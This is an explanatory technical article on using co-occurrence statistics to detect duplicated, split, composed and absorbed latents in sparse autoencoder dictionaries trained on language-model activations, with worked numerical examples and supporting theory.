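# Using co-occurrence statistics to find duplicated, split and absorbed features in sparse dictionaries

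## Sparse dictionaries and how they can divide concepts wrongly

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can inspect. Each part is a latent, a unit that fires on only a few inputs. An SAE may have thousands or millions of latents, which together make up a sparse dictionary, and any one input activates only a handful of them. Researchers can easily record which latents fire on the same inputs, and they use these records to look for faults in the dictionary, such as two latents that represent the same concept or one concept split across several latents.

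Sparse dictionaries are learned from activation vectors. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and updates that list at each layer. The list at a given layer is that layer's activation vector, which has 2,304 entries in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Single entries seldom have a clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

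### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A feature here is a variable that the model itself represents, such as "this word starts with S". The standard assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present.

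An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks take advantage of this by storing more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

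Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading taken along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which two on-or-off features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h signals the first feature and a negative h signals the second. This works whenever at most one is present. When both are present, they cancel and neither is detected. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens on a fraction p² of inputs, or one in ten thousand when p is 0.01. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as the features sharing space rarely occur together.

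### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Its encoder takes the activation vector x and computes how strongly each latent fires; its decoder adds up one direction per active latent to rebuild x:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each row of W_enc acts as a detector for one latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction which that latent writes into the reconstruction x̂. The b terms are constant offsets. The activation rule σ makes most entries of f(x) exactly zero, and three versions of it are common:

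- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone.
- TopK keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the others to zero.
- JumpReLU sets to zero any value below a threshold, which training fits separately for each latent.

Training minimises a loss with two main parts, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in the general form

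$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. In the second, S penalizes activity among the latents and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The original choice for S was the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latents' strengths. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly, so it doesn't need this penalty. The loss doesn't measure how the model's later layers use x or whether the latents are meaningful. Researchers hope that a sparse code will also be meaningful.

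Researchers also choose a dictionary's width, the number of latents, in advance. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents to the same 512-neuron layer, so a dictionary's width is not a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues distinguish "latents" from "features" because the aim is to find out whether the two coincide.

### Duplicates, splits, compounds and gaps

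While studying how language models spell, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". They call the first the parent and the second the child, because the first is present whenever the second is. Let *s* be the parent's direction and *t* the child's. A reader would expect one latent that fires on every S-word and writes *s*, and another that fires on "short" and writes *t*, so both should be active on "short".

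A duplicate is a latent that fires on nearly the same inputs as another and writes nearly the same direction. Here it would be another "starts with S" latent that also writes *s*. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) call this redundancy and define it by the decoder alone, as distinct latents with near-identical directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it among the standard failure modes of SAEs in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates, since two identical latents at half strength incur the same L1 penalty as one at full strength. A TopK rule discourages them more, because the copy uses up one of the k places.

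In feature splitting, one latent in a narrow dictionary is replaced by several more specific latents in a wider dictionary. For example, a "starts with S" latent might become one latent for capital S and one for lowercase s. Chanin and colleagues observed this split for the letter L and judged it not necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and can be combined to cover all the L-words. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the benign case as one where the broad latent's range roughly equals the union of the specific latents' ranges, with almost no overlap among them.

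Researchers disagree about how harmless splitting is. Bricken and colleagues, who first described it, found that a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into three as the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 latents. One fired mostly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction they had not been looking for. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal list of features and that a smaller one gives a coarser summary of the same list. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more concerned. Suppose a "punctuation" latent splits into comma, period and question-mark latents, but the model itself computes with punctuation as a general category. Each new latent is easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer contains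 the variable the model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises the same concern. A split can therefore be harmless to someone collecting S-words and still misrepresent how the model works, depending on which level of generality the model uses.

Composition occurs when one latent represents a combination of features that can each occur without the other. Starting with S and being capitalised are independent in this sense, so a faithful code for "Short" would use one latent for each. Sparsity favours a single "capital S" latent, because it needs one active latent instead of two. Leask and colleagues illustrate this incentive with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one per combination, need only one active. When they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions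 of the first, a latent for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Composition is not sharply distinct from splitting, since the "capital S" latent is both a fragment of "starts with S" and a compound of two features. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that latents both split and merge as dictionaries widen, so a latent in a wider dictionary can have more than one parent in a narrower one.

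Feature absorption is the most troublesome of the four. A general latent fails to fire on some of its own cases because a more specific latent carries the general direction there:

| Token | Expected dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | S-latent writes *s* | S-latent writes *s* |
| "short" | S-latent writes *s*, "short" latent writes *t* | "short" latent writes *s* + *t* |

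Both dictionaries rebuild the two tokens equally well, but the one with absorption uses one active latent on "short" where the other uses two, so it has the lower loss. Its S latent then fires on words that start with S, except "short". Chanin and colleagues stress how arbitrary such exceptions are. Someone who reads the words on which this latent fires will see only S-words and can't guess which ones are missing. With a capital/lowercase split, by contrast, one can name the boundary between the two latents. The gaps matter most to anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm, and Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as things one might want to track without exceptions.

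Bricken and colleagues found a similar case before absorption had a name. A latent for Arabic script failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic-script latent was active in exactly those places. Absorption would produce this firing pattern, but it also requires the second latent to carry the first one's direction, which they did not test.

### Three standards for a dictionary

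A dictionary can rebuild the activations accurately. Its latents can also be describable, meaning that someone can say in words when each one fires, and faithful, meaning that they correspond to the variables the model computes with. Researchers can measure accuracy and describability fairly directly, but they can't infer faithfulness from them.

Absorption shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having the right features, since the faulty dictionary in the table reconstructs as well as the sound one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how far reconstruction and feature recovery can differ. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare, with about 20 active at a time. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct width and number of active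 latents. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent, while the TopK version found 43%. The type of SAE clearly made a difference, but one that could not be seen from the reconstruction scores alone. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

Describability is also a flawed test of a latent. Zhang and Wang describe the usual automated version, in which one language model reads passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes an explanation, and a second model uses the explanation to predict the latent's activity on new passages. Because the explanation is based on passages where the latent fires, it can miss absorption, in which the latent fails to fire where it should. People can also find patterns in sentences selected by a random direction. Shi and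 colleagues recount a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others on the language model BERT, in which annotators saw the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found a common pattern in 80% of cases when the direction was one of the model's own coordinates and in 82% when it was random, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random. Even a random direction tends to give similar sentences similar scores, so its highest-scoring sentences often have something in common that annotators can describe.

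Korznikov and colleagues found much the same with SAEs trained on real language models. They froze either the decoder directions or the encoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The result is a little less damning for the version with limited movement, because it still had room for real learning. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start. Even so, a score that barely separates the two kinds of dictionary is poor evidence that either has found the model's variables.

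Co-occurrence statistics should also be interpreted cautiously because activations reflect the text as well as the model. "Short" starts with S, so any dictionary trained on English will encounter the two together whether or not the model uses that fact. When Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled a model's weights and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations, they still got latents for single words, though few of the other latents made sense. For evidence of faithfulness, they looked at each latent's effects on the model's output, which the SAE's training never uses. Faithfulness is hard to judge even in principle, because a model may itself merge two correlated features into one. As Shi and colleagues point out, a dictionary that merges them is then describing the model correctly, even if it looks wrong beside a list of human concepts.

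### The appeal of counting

Direct tests for these faults are laborious. To detect absorption, Chanin and colleagues needed a labelled concept, a classifier trained on the labels to detect that concept, and ablations, in which they switched off a latent and measured the change in the model's output. They did this for first letters, where spelling supplies the labels. Most of what a language model represents has no labels, and researchers can't write tests for concepts they haven't thought of.

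Running the dictionary over ordinary text and counting which latents fire together avoids all of that. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, but if some 60 latents are active on a token, that token adds to the counts of fewer than 1,800 pairs. A single pass over a large body of text can therefore cover every pair without anyone choosing what to look for. The faults should also show up in the counts. Duplicates should nearly always fire together, while an absorbed parent and its child should almost never do so, even though the parent's concept is present whenever the child's is.

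Co-occurrence counts describe how a dictionary behaves on a body of text, and the dictionary was trained with a loss that rewards compactness. It is unclear whether the counts can show that the dictionary has found the variables the model uses, or only how it has divided up the activations.

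## How co-occurrence is measured and what each case looks like

Every co-occurrence statistic for a pair of latents starts from four counts. A researcher runs the dictionary over N tokens, notes whether latents i and j fire on each one, and sorts the tokens into a two-by-two table:

| | j fires | j silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| i fires | a | b | nᵢ |
| i silent | c | d | N − nᵢ |
| Total | nⱼ | N − nⱼ | N |

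The number of shared firings, a, means little by itself, since two latents that both fire often will overlap often. If they fired independently, latent j would be active on the same fraction of i's tokens as of all tokens, so the expected number of shared firings is

$$E = \frac{n_i\,n_j}{N}$$

### The measures

Lift is the observed number of shared firings divided by the expected number:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{a}{E} = \frac{aN}{n_i\,n_j}$$

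Lift equals 1 for independent latents. Epidemiologists use the same ratio to find diseases that tend to occur in the same patients. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues point out in *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* (2018) that its logarithm is pointwise mutual information, which language researchers use to measure how strongly two words are associated. They also warn that the ratio can be unduly large for rare diseases. Rare latents have the same problem. If two latents each fire on 5 of 10,000 tokens and share only one of those tokens, their lift is 400.

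Jaccard similarity divides the shared firings by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two latents fires:

$$J = \frac{a}{n_i + n_j - a}$$

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom mapped groups of co-occurring latents in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They chose Jaccard because a few latents fire on very many tokens, and raw counts would link those latents to almost everything. Jaccard leaves out d, the tokens on which neither latent fires, so it doesn't account for how often two latents would fire together by chance. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. The Dice score equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so it ranks pairs in the same order.

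The phi coefficient uses all four cells:

$$\phi = \frac{aN - n_i\,n_j}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\;n_j\,(N-n_j)}}$$

*Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* (Olivier and Bell, 2013) shows that the phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two binary variables. Phi is zero when two latents fire independently. It lies between −1 and 1, but the range possible for a given pair depends on how often each latent fires.

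Lift, Jaccard and phi are all symmetric, so they can't show which of two latents is the more general. The two conditional probabilities can:

$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{a}{n_j} \qquad P(j \mid i) = \frac{a}{n_i}$$

If P(i | j) is close to 1 and P(j | i) is low, j fires almost only when i does, but i usually fires without j, as expected if j is a child of i. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) call this condition activation coverage in *Tree SAE* and note that earlier work relied on it to find parents and children. The condition does not account for how often i fires overall.

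Normalised mutual information measures how much knowing whether one latent fires tells you about the other:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(i;j)}{\sqrt{H(i)\,H(j)}}$$

Here H(i) is the entropy of latent i's firing, or how uncertain it is whether i will fire, and I(i; j) is how much knowing whether j fires reduces that uncertainty. The measure doesn't show the direction of the association, so a positive score can mean that the two latents fire together more often than chance or less often.

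All of these measures treat a latent that barely fires like one that fires at full strength. The Pearson correlation of the activation strengths themselves does not:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(f_i, f_j)}{\sigma(f_i)\,\sigma(f_j)}$$

Phi and the correlation of activation strengths, r, differ under partial absorption, where, as *C²R* (2026) describes it, the child latent carries only part of the general feature. The parent latent can then still fire on the child's tokens, but more weakly. Suppose that in 10,000 tokens a parent fires at strength 10 on 900 tokens and at strength 4 on another 100, and its child fires only on those 100, at strength 10. Phi is 0.30, the same as if the parent fired at full strength throughout, but r drops from 0.30 to 0.11. However, a few very strong activations can dominate r, and strengths may also vary for reasons unrelated to absorption.

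### Five pairs on 10,000 tokens

The following made-up pairs show what each fault should look like in a sample of 10,000 tokens.

Two duplicates fire on 1,000 tokens each and share 950. By chance they would share 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 100. Their Jaccard similarity and phi are

$$J = \frac{950}{1{,}000 + 1{,}000 - 950} = 0.90$$

$$\phi = \frac{950 \times 10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 9{,}000} = \frac{8{,}500{,}000}{9{,}000{,}000} = 0.94$$

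A clean parent fires on 1,000 tokens and its child on 100 of the same tokens. Jaccard is 100/1,000 = 0.10, and

$$\phi = \frac{100 \times 10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times 100}{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 9{,}000 \times 100 \times 9{,}900}} = \frac{900{,}000}{2{,}985{,}000} = 0.30$$

If the child absorbs the parent on those 100 tokens, the parent fires on only the other 900 and the two share nothing:

$$\phi = \frac{0 - 900 \times 100}{\sqrt{900 \times 9{,}100 \times 100 \times 9{,}900}} = \frac{-90{,}000}{2{,}847{,}000} = -0.03$$

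Two exclusive splits divide a concept into 600 and 400 tokens, again with nothing shared:

$$\phi = \frac{0 - 600 \times 400}{\sqrt{600 \times 9{,}400 \times 400 \times 9{,}600}} = \frac{-240{,}000}{4{,}654{,}000} = -0.05$$

The last pair consists of two unrelated latents that fire on 100 tokens each and happen not to meet.

| Pair | Firings | Shared | Expected | Lift | Jaccard | Phi | P(first given second) | NMI |
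|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1,000 and 1,000 | 950 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Clean parent and child | 1,000 and 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Absorbed parent and child | 900 and 100 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Exclusive splits | 600 and 400 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Unrelated rare latents | 100 and 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.002 |

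Duplicates stand out on Jaccard, phi and mutual information. Lift does not distinguish them, because it is slightly higher for the clean parent and child. The simple matching coefficient, (a + d)/N, is even worse for sparse latents. In this example it gives the duplicates 0.99 and the unrelated latents 0.98, because nearly all of the agreement comes from tokens on which neither latent fires. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) compared this coefficient with four other measures for grouping latents.

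The clean parent and child have a low Jaccard similarity and a moderate phi. Their conditional probabilities identify them, because the parent fires on all of the child's tokens and the child fires on a tenth of the parent's.

The last three rows look alike. Lift, Jaccard and both conditional probabilities are exactly zero for all of them. Phi does differ from row to row, but when a is zero its formula reduces to

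$$\phi = -\sqrt{\frac{p_i\,p_j}{(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}}$$

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the fractions of tokens on which each latent fires. The value depends only on the firing rates. The exclusive splits have a more negative phi than the absorbed pair only because the rarer of the two splits fires on 400 tokens and the absorbing child on 100. Any two latents with firings of 900 and 100 and none in common would have the same phi as the absorbed pair, whatever their meanings.

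The formal definition of absorption in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* depends on where the parent's concept is present, which the table doesn't record. The table's four counts cover only two latents, so they aren't enough to state the definition.

Slightly negative values are also typical. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured phi for all 209 million pairs in a dictionary of 20,480 latents trained on GPT-2 Large. About 76% were negative, and the median was −0.0005. The highest values were about 0.13, well below the 0.30 of the clean parent and child and the 0.94 of the duplicates above. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also report no nearly identical latents in the dictionaries they checked. Duplicates are the easiest fault to detect with counts, but they may be scarce in dictionaries like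 these.

### How often chance produces a zero

For the absorbed pair, we would expect 9 shared firings by chance, so a count of zero seems informative. When the expected count is E, the Poisson approximation gives a probability of e^(−E) of seeing none, and e^(−9) is about 1 in 8,000. An exact calculation, which counts the ways to place the child's 100 firings among the 9,100 tokens where the parent does not fire, gives about 1 in 13,000.

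That would be strong evidence if a researcher had picked this one pair in advance. But if all 134 million pairs in a 16,384-latent dictionary were independent and had an expected count of 9, more than 10,000 would share no tokens by chance.

Most pairs have a far lower expected count. If 60 latents are active on an average token, the average latent fires on about 37 tokens in 10,000, and two such latents would fire together by chance on about 0.13 tokens on average. The probability that they never fire together is then 87%, so well over 100 million pairs, involving most of the latents in the dictionary, would have a count of zero.

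More text helps because the number of tokens that two independent latents are expected to share by chance grows in proportion to the number scanned. This expected count must be about 19 to expect less than one false alarm among 134 million independent pairs. Reaching it takes only about 21,000 tokens for latents as frequent as the absorbed pair, 1.4 million for two latents of average frequency, and 1.9 billion for two that each fire once in 10,000 tokens. Levinson's scan of GPT-2 Large covered 35 million tokens, enough for two latents of average frequency to share about 340 by chance. For a Gemma dictionary with 65,536 latents, and so more than 2 billion pairs, Levinson scanned only 5 million tokens. Two latents of average frequency would share about 12 of those by chance, and Levinson calls that scan underpowered.

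Standard statistical methods can account for much of the co-occurrence that arises by chance. Fotouhi and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which stays valid when expected counts are small. For a different kind of explanation graph, Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, suggests shuffling one variable's values to see what chance would produce, then controlling the share of false discoveries across all pairs. Both methods overstate significance if they treat neighbouring tokens as independent observations, because latents often fire in runs and 100 firings may come from only a handful of passages.

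The last three rows of the example would be hard to distinguish even with unlimited text. A latent for Korean text and a latent for Python code rarely fire on the same token, and a large enough sample will show that the two are statistically dependent. But exclusive splits and absorbed pairs are dependent too. Clarke and colleagues found many pairs in real dictionaries that fire together much less often than independence predicts.

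### What a narrower dictionary adds

A second dictionary can supply part of the missing record. Suppose a researcher trains a narrower SAE on the same activations. It has no room for a latent devoted to "short", so its "starts with S" latent fires on all 1,000 S-words. The researcher can then compare each latent of the wide dictionary with this narrow parent on the same 10,000 tokens:

| Latent in the wide dictionary | Firings | Shared with narrow parent | Jaccard | Phi | P(narrow parent given latent) |
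|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S latent with a gap | 900 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1 |
| "Short" latent | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Unrelated latent | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

The wide S latent looks like a near-duplicate of the narrow parent, and the "short" latent looks like the narrow parent's child, but the two wide latents never fire together. The narrow parent fires on 100 tokens that the wide S latent misses, and the "short" latent fires on all of them. An unrelated latent with 100 firings would be expected to cover only one. The comparison also rules out the Korean and Python latents, which share no narrow parent.

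Exclusive splits look different from absorption if they are fairly even. With 600 and 400 tokens, the two latents have phis of 0.76 and 0.61 with the narrow parent, so neither is a near-duplicate of it. But a split into 900 and 100 would produce the same counts as absorption. *C²R* treats splitting and full absorption as the same limit of a single formula. In Chanin and colleagues' account of absorption, the practical difference is whether someone can name the boundary between the two latents, which can't be determined from firing counts.

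Phi between dictionaries can also show how cleanly a broad latent has divided. When rare, exclusive latents together cover a broad one, the square of each latent's phi with the broad latent is roughly its share of the broad latent's firings, so the squares should add up to about 1. Levinson compared an ordinary dictionary with one trained to have less overlap among its latents. The ordinary dictionary had a single latent for the word "let", while the other had separate latents for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission. Their phis with the single "let" latent were 0.69, 0.49 and 0.44, and the squares add up to about 0.9, close to what a clean division would give. For "too", the latents for "excessively" and "also" had phis of 0.71 and 0.80. Those squares add up to 1.14, which is impossible for exclusive latents, so the two must overlap, although their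 descriptions suggest separate meanings.

Absorption could also be more scattered than in the example. If 100 latents each took over one token of the gap, none would cover more of it than the unrelated latent above would by chance. A researcher would then need a much larger sample, or would have to combine evidence from many small absorbers. A gap that no other latent fills is weak evidence of absorption on its own, because it may be a set of missed cases.

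### Choices that change the counts

#### Firing thresholds

Researchers must choose an activation threshold above which a latent counts as firing. Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 in GPT-2 Small to reduce noise, and Li and colleagues used 1 in Gemma 2 2B. In the partial-absorption example, where the parent fires at strength 4 on the child's tokens, a threshold of 5 would remove all 100 shared firings. The pair would then look fully absorbed instead of like a clean parent and child, even though the dictionary had not changed.

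A threshold of zero causes the opposite error. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". By activation coverage, a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was its child, because the time latent fired weakly on all of those words.

BatchTopK, a version of TopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Levinson therefore gave each latent a fixed threshold, chosen so that it would fire about as often as it had under BatchTopK.

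#### Dense latents

Some latents fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. To test whether these dense latents are an accident of training, Sun and colleagues removed the directions the latents cover from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new dictionary contained almost no dense latents, so the originals had been responding to something in the model's activations. Some tracked a token's position in the sentence or paragraph, some its part of speech, and others the model's uncertainty about the next token. The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

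Dense latents can look like the parents of most other latents. Cao and colleagues examined one that fired on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Most of the sparser, interpretable latents had perfect activation coverage with it. A latent that fires independently of the dense one would have a coverage of only 0.20, so these false parent-child pairs were statistically dependent even though they had no meaning in common. Comparing coverage with chance would therefore not have removed them.

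Cao and colleagues therefore added a test based on direction. They trained a simple classifier to find the direction of the child's concept, and required both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to align with it:

$$S = \min\left(d^{*}\cdot d_{child},\; d^{*}\cdot d_{parent}\right)$$

Here d* is the direction the classifier finds. The dense latent aligned poorly with the concepts of its ten supposed children, and the time latent aligned poorly with the political concept. Because the classifier learns from the child latent's firings, this test depends on that latent being sound.

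Dense latents can also imitate exclusive splits. Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so each covers one half of the same line. The two should almost never fire together. If each fires on 40% of tokens and they never overlap, their phi is −0.67, far lower than an absorbed pair of rare latents could reach. Sorting pairs by phi, most negative first, would therefore tend to list these opposite pairs before any cases of absorption.

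#### The ceiling on phi

Phi can reach 1 only if both latents fire equally often. When latent j is the rarer one, the maximum is

$$\phi_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_j\,(1-p_i)}{p_i\,(1-p_j)}}$$

The highest possible phi for firing rates of 10% and 1% is 0.30, which the clean parent and child in the example already reach. One of Levinson's latents responded specifically to Adobe Flash software and had a phi of only 0.17 with a broader latent for "flash" in the ordinary dictionary. A phi of 0.17 is the maximum for a latent that fires about 3% as often as the broad one. A cutoff of 0.2 would have discarded the Adobe Flash latent, although automated scoring rated it the most interpretable in Levinson's Gemma comparison.

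Dividing phi by its maximum is a common correction. It gives a score of 1 to every child that fires only when its parent fires, as the conditional probability already does. Olivier and Bell advise caution with the correction when the two rates are far apart, and prefer the odds ratio, ad/(bc), which has no upper limit. In sparse dictionaries, empty cells often make the odds ratio infinite, as for the clean parent and child, or zero, as for every pair that never fires together.

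#### Start-of-text tokens

Many language models receive a special token at the start of each passage. Clarke and colleagues found that this token produced strong co-occurrence among latents in Gemma 2 2B, and they excluded it along with other special tokens. The problem did not arise with GPT-2 Small because the SAE's developers had left the token out of the training data.

A few such tokens can raise phi considerably. If passages are 128 tokens long, a sample of 10,000 tokens contains about 78 start-of-text tokens. Two unrelated latents that each fire on all of these and on 100 ordinary tokens, with no ordinary tokens in common, have a phi of 0.43, higher than that of the clean parent and child.

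#### Tokens or documents

Co-occurrence can mean firing on the same token or in the same stretch of text. Li and colleagues counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired within the same 256-token block, because they wanted to find latents that share a subject, such as mathematics or code. Of the five measures they used for this purpose, phi produced the groups that most closely matched the geometry of the decoder directions.

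Block-level counts hide absorption. If firings were spread evenly through the text, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens would appear in 92% of blocks, and one that fires on 9% would appear in nearly all. The absorbed S latent does not fire on "short", but it fires on another S-word in nearly every block that contains "short", so at the block level the pair looks like a parent and child without absorption.

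Combining several tokens into one value also makes latents seem more active. In a study of chatbot personas, *Many Are My Names* (2026) takes each latent's highest activation across the occurrences of "you" or "I" in a sample. Because this gives a latent several chances to fire, the study requires latents for these words to be active in 60% of samples, compared with 40% for words that occur once. The 40% threshold allows for splitting, on the assumption that an average feature is divided among 2.5 latents, each of which fires on its own share of the samples.

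#### The choice of text

Li and colleagues counted co-occurrence on The Pile, a large mixed collection that includes code and scientific papers, while Levinson used web pages. The choice of text affects the co-occurrence expected by chance as well as the number of examples. Suppose two latents fire only in legal documents, and independently of each other within them. If legal documents make up a tenth of the text, the pair's lift over the whole collection is 10, the same as for the clean parent and child. If they make up a hundredth, the lift is 100. Counting within one kind of text at a time removes this effect but leaves fewer tokens for observing rare latents.

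## What theory says about features that occur together

A dictionary that absorbs "starts with S" into its "short" latent has a lower training loss. Theorists have worked out when absorption lowers the loss and when a dictionary can still recover features that occur together.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss for one parent and one child, whose directions *s* and *t* have length one and are at right angles. A token with only the parent has the activation vector *s*, and a token with both has *s* + *t*. The child never appears alone. The proof compares dictionaries that differ in a number δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

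| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | *s* − δ*t* | *s* |
| Child | *t* | *t* + δ*s* |

Each latent's strength is the inner product of its encoder direction with the activation vector, or zero if that is negative. On a token with only the parent, the parent latent fires at strength 1 and the child latent is silent, so the reconstruction is *s*. On a token with both, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

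$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average L1 penalty is not the same:

$$p_{\text{parent only}} + (2-\delta)\,p_{\text{both}}$$

Each increase in δ lowers the L1 penalty, so training with this penalty encourages even partial absorption. If 10,000 tokens include 100 occurrences of "short" and 900 other S-words, the penalty falls from 0.11 without absorption to 0.10 with full absorption. A penalty on the number of active latents falls only when δ reaches 1, because that is when the number active on "short" drops from two to one.

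In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as δ rises. Bricken and colleagues instead fixed every decoder direction at length one, so the child latent would have to fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same vector. The L1 penalty for "short" is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less than in the proof.

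This argument shows that absorption beats the clean solution, but not that it is the best solution overall. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a more general result by working out what any local optimum must look like, whatever the data. The analysis uses an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder directions, and allows any non-negative strengths, including ones a real encoder could not compute.

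For a dictionary of two latents, i and j, let θ be the angle between the two decoder directions. Suppose j's strengths are shifted so that their mean is zero, then scaled so that the lowest value is −1. The condition is that −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest of these scaled strengths on the tokens where i is inactive.

A clean parent and child fail this test. The child is inactive on every token where the parent is inactive, so its scaled strength there is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so both latents must write the same direction. A parent and child with different directions are therefore never at a local optimum, and training can lower the loss by making them exclusive, through absorption or splitting. Dorrell shows that exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" are stable if their directions are at right angles, and at any angle if at least half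 of all tokens belong to none of the categories.

Two strongly correlated features can still satisfy the stability condition if each sometimes fires at full strength while the other is inactive. Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions on their training data and increasingly violate them on data less like it. Counts from unfamiliar text may therefore include pairs that training would have separated.

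### The same firings with different directions

Even when a parent and child latent do fire together, their firings leave their directions open. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an identity that shows why. Let the parent have strength z_p and direction a_p, and the child z_c and a_c. For any μ ≥ 0,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \mu z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \mu a_p)$$

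The right-hand side removes some of the parent's direction from the child latent and compensates by making the parent latent fire more strongly. The parent is already active whenever the child is, so each latent still fires on the same tokens as before.

Absorption is the same exchange with a negative μ. Setting μ = −δ gives the dictionaries in Chanin and colleagues' proof. Peng and colleagues exclude negative values because they allow the child to be stronger than the parent on some inputs, where the parent latent's strength would have to fall below zero. If both features always have strength 1, as in the proof, μ can go down to −1:

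| μ | Parent latent's strength on "short" | "Short" latent writes | Cosine between decoder directions | Shared firings | Phi | L1 cost of "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | *t* − *s* | −0.71 | 100 | 0.30 | 3.41 |
| 0 | 1 | *t* | 0 | 100 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | *t* + 0.5*s* | 0.45 | 100 | 0.30 | 1.62 |
| −1 | 0 | *t* + *s* | 0.71 | 0 | −0.03 | 1.41 |

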